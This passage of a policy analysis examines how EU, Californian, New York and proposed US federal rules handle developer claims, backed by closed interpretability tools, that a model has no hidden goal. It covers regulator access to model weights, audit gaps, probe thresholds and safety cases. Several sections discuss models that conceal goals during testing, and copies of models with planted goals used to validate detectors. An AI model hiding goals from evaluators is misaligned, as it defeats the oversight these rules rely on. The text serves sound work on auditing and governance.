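| California's SB 53 | Yes | The public sees a summary, which can leave out trade secrets | No |
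| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Much the same as in California | No |

### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude, and for the systems that companies build on them, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A claim that Claude has no hidden goal falls under the rules for models. These have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make models released before then comply. The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

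Annex XI of the act, reproduced in its current form in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires developers of these models to describe in detail how they evaluated the models and what they found. They can use public protocols and tools or other methods, so a developer may rely on a closed tool. The developer must set out its criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. A careful developer would also report how often the tool misses planted flaws, but the annex doesn't require error rates, and it doesn't mention activations or interpretability.

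The public has no right to this documentation. Businesses that build on the model get a shorter document, which doesn't have to include evaluation results.

The Commission can request the full documentation and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer has complied. That could include a probe's threshold or a list of every tool the team tried. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an incomplete or misleading answer. A developer that ran five tools, four of which raised alarms, would risk such a fine if the Commission asked for all the results and it reported only the fifth. This should discourage developers from hiding unfavourable runs, provided the Commission knows to ask about them.

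The Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92 if documents aren't enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the model's weights and for permission to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. The rule on access doesn't mention interpretability, but that phrase seems to cover both reading and steering activations. The access can also include everything available to the developer's own employees. OpenAI promised outside researchers similar access and gave them much less, but a developer that refuses the Commission risks a fine.

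Anthropic's employees can run the NLA that the company trained on Claude, so the Commission has a good argument that it may run the NLA too. A developer might reply that Article 92 covers access to the model and that the NLA is separate software. The article's text doesn't settle this. Even if the developer won, the Commission could train its own tool on the activations.

The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging, so that the developer can't learn which prompts the Commission tried. This is a sensible precaution, given the report that Meta tracked Japanese regulators' searches and deleted material those searches would have found.

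When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with an AI provider, and any contract they have had with one during at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all work with developers under agreements, so a strict reading would count against the organisations with the most experience. But the Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so it can still appoint these organisations.

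A developer could also have a closed tool's results used against it. If the Commission proposes a fine, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents in the file, under confidentiality terms. But the regulation doesn't give them a right to run the tools that produced those documents.

The Commission's powers may not reach models that a company uses only in-house. The act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has a similar gap, since Transluce can't publish results about internal models.

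### High-risk systems and the right to an explanation

The act's high-risk uses include ranking job applicants, scoring people's credit and helping police assess the reliability of evidence. A company that builds such a system must prepare the documentation described in Annex IV. This covers its testing procedures, metrics, test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. Requiring all reports should stop a company from filing only the favorable one, but it won't help if the company never wrote reports on its other test runs.

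Annex IV's closest requirement to interpretability concerns the technical measures that help a system's users, such as recruiters reading a candidate's score, interpret its outputs. It doesn't cover inspectors reading the model's activations. Under Article 14, human overseers should also be able to "correctly interpret" a system's outputs, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that the article sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. They think a company could satisfy it with a picture of which words the model attended to, even though this may not reveal how the model reached its answer.

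Under the EU AI Act, the company checks its own compliance for most high-risk uses. In other cases a notified body, an outside certifier approved by an EU country, reviews the documentation. The certifier can demand further tests, and it must run its own if the company's tests don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model's parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed, and trade-secret law still applies. A certifier that doubted a company's probe would therefore have to exhaust those other means before it could build its own.

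These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason. Those standards could in principle specify how a company should validate an interpretability tool, or adopt something like Mahale's rule for when a company may file a claim about a circuit.

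Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. If a bank uses such a system to refuse someone a loan, the bank, not the AI developer, must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require the bank to reveal how it produced the explanation, and it doesn't give the applicant a way to test it. So the applicant has little protection against a bank that picks whichever plausible explanation is hardest to contest. Article 86 depends on the rules about which systems count as high-risk, and lawmakers postponed those rules but not the article itself, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

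### The code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, finalized in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to state-of-the-art evaluations. The code's examples include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and models with planted traits. Readings of activations aren't among the examples, but the list is open-ended.

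Signatories also commit to letting qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Seth and Sankarapu classify the code's accepted evidence as behavioural, meaning that an evaluator could collect it by querying the model. A signatory could add a reading from a closed interpretability tool, but an outside evaluator who can only query the model couldn't check it.

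### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to use outside evaluators. They can also redact trade secrets, so a developer can publish a tool's result and withhold everything about the tool.

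The state can't test the model, but the law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a statement relied on a closed tool, it would be hard to prove false. A developer could truthfully report "We found no hidden goal" even if its tool misses most hidden goals.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than the amended act. It required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to replicate them. Few provisions in any AI law would have made closed tools harder to rely on. The governor signed the act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach.

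### Federal bills

Congress hasn't passed a law on any of this. A few days before the first of the main proposals appeared, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

That proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that these could include three states' laws on frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft would require reports much like those California requires.

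Under the draft, "independent verification organizations" licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would audit the largest developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The government could use licensing to require competence, but auditors would still need access to a model's activations to check an interpretability tool's reading, and a licence alone doesn't provide that access.

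Anthropic has proposed a different arrangement in a draft bill that Politico published in October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). They would have to report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That condition rules out the most direct form of influence, but if developers could also choose their evaluators, the bill would risk the problem seen with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

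The burden of proof may matter more than the payment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Under such a rule, a developer with a closed tool wouldn't have to prove that the tool works, and the government would struggle to prove a danger that only the developer has the means to look for.

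Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill by Obernolte and Trahan, and argues that the draft could make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic says the draft contains sensible policies that the company has advocated since June, but has agreed to revise the wording on state laws. By early December none of the three proposals had become law.

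### Do the laws assume checks that nobody can make?

Seth and Sankarapu argue in a May 2026 position paper that governments increasingly want assurance about things outsiders can't verify, such as the absence of hidden objectives. They call this mismatch an audit gap. To measure it, they reviewed 21 documents, of which 17 are laws, codes and guidelines issued since 2019 in 13 jurisdictions and four are included for comparison.

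One comparison of AI laws and audit rules ranks access on a scale adapted from Casper and colleagues, from querying and documents at the bottom to full weights and state powers at the top. There is a gap when a document accepts evidence that assumes more access than independent evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. The comparison rates a document amber if special access arrangements could close the gap and red if no method that evaluators regularly use could close it. SB 53 was rated red, and the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk were rated amber. Only Singapore's testing programme was partly green, because it mostly covers claims that anyone can test by querying a system, such as how accurate it is for different groups of people.

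The general point is convincing. A model that hides a goal throughout a test leaves the same record as a model without that goal, so no amount of querying can distinguish them. The ratings are less reliable because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. They also wrongly state that SB 53 dropped civil penalties.

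Seth and Sankarapu's rating of SB 53 also depends on reading a good deal into the law. It accepts a developer's own tests and documents as evidence, which rank near the bottom of their scale. They rate the law red because they think its references to catastrophic risk imply that a developer can rule out hidden objectives. But the law asks developers to assess and disclose risks, not to prove that a hidden objective is absent. That requirement may be too weak, but it doesn't demand the impossible. Seth and Sankarapu accept that their ratings are partly a matter of judgement.

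The paper also predates the Commission's new access rules. In principle, the Commission can now get white-box access to any general-purpose model on the EU market. If it uses that power, much of what it still lacks will be interpretability tools. Independent evaluators elsewhere still depend on what developers choose to offer.

### A pilot for checking internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators who already work with developers to try checking some internal evidence. Their proposed pilot would be voluntary and has six parts:

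1. The developer makes a claim that the evaluator can test on examples she controls, such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons".
2. It backs the claim with three kinds of evidence: a probe that detects such requests from activations, an experiment showing which components the refusals depend on, and a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.
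3. The evaluator or another independent body sets minimum scores in advance.
4. The evaluator repeats each experiment inside a secure computing environment that keeps the weights and training data sealed.
5. Both sides fix a budget for computing beforehand, for example one day on a single high-end chip.
6. The evaluator publishes the outcome whatever it is.

The fourth step relies on the developer's published code, so it couldn't include a fully closed tool. The weights could stay secret, which is a fair compromise.

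Seth and Sankarapu suggest a minimum AUROC of 0.95 for the probe, which is a weaker requirement than it looks. It means that the probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 95% of the time. But a developer also has to choose the score at which the probe flags a request. If scores for both kinds of request follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests will catch only about half of the harmful ones. The evaluator should also set a minimum share of harmful requests that the probe must catch at a stated false-alarm rate.

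It is also unclear how the pilot would handle a claim that a model has no hidden goal. To test a tool, the evaluator needs examples where she knows the right answer. She can easily write requests about biological weapons, but to test a tool that looks for hidden goals, she would need copies of the model with planted goals. The pilot would therefore probably begin with claims that evaluators can already test fairly well by questioning the model.

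Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge other limits. They think probes and small experiments are feasible now on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but secure environments can't yet handle the full set on the largest models. They also take seriously the objection that the pilot might replace one kind of weak evidence with another that only looks more scientific. In response, they would require three kinds of evidence to agree. If the pilot still failed, they would stop asking developers for claims that nobody can support. They would change their minds about the need for internal evidence if ordinary behavioural tests began to catch hidden objectives routinely before release.

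### How would a safety-case reviewer treat a closed result?

The EU's documentation rules require a developer to report what it tested and what it found. In a safety case, the developer argues from evidence that its system is safe, so a reviewer can also reject a true result that doesn't support that conclusion. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare AI safety cases with those in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and find the AI versions deficient. One fault is resting a claim directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. In a published example, test results immediately follow the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. "The model has no hidden goal, because our tool found none" has the same fault. It skips the step of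 arguing that the tool would have found such a goal in this model. If the developer won't share the tool's error rates, or any means of checking them, the reviewer can treat that step only as an assumption.

Even a good interpretability tool would fall far short of what a safety case needs. If a clean result leaves a 1.1% chance of a hidden goal, and only one hidden goal in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe within a year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1.1 in 100,000 per year. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues set a limit of one in ten million, which is about 110 times lower. The developer would need other safeguards to close that gap, and the reviewer would spend most of her time on those.

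Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that AI safety cases tend to present a system as safe because the developer looked for problems just before release and found none. Aircraft engineers test engines, for example against bird strikes, but they also rely on decisions made throughout the design to reduce the risk of failure. A safety case should cover the whole life of a system, from early development until it goes out of use. Otherwise it can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

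On this view, a closed tool could contribute more during development than just before release. A safety case could describe a fault that the tool helped to find, such as the training data that caused the Russian answers, and how engineers corrected it. A report that the same tool found nothing the week before release would be much less useful to the reviewer.

The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because engineers know how an engine works from having designed it, whereas nobody designs the mechanisms inside a language model. The model's developer therefore has fewer design decisions to point to and must rely more on tests. That is a reason to accept test evidence that an aviation reviewer might find thin, but also to be stricter about whether the tests work.
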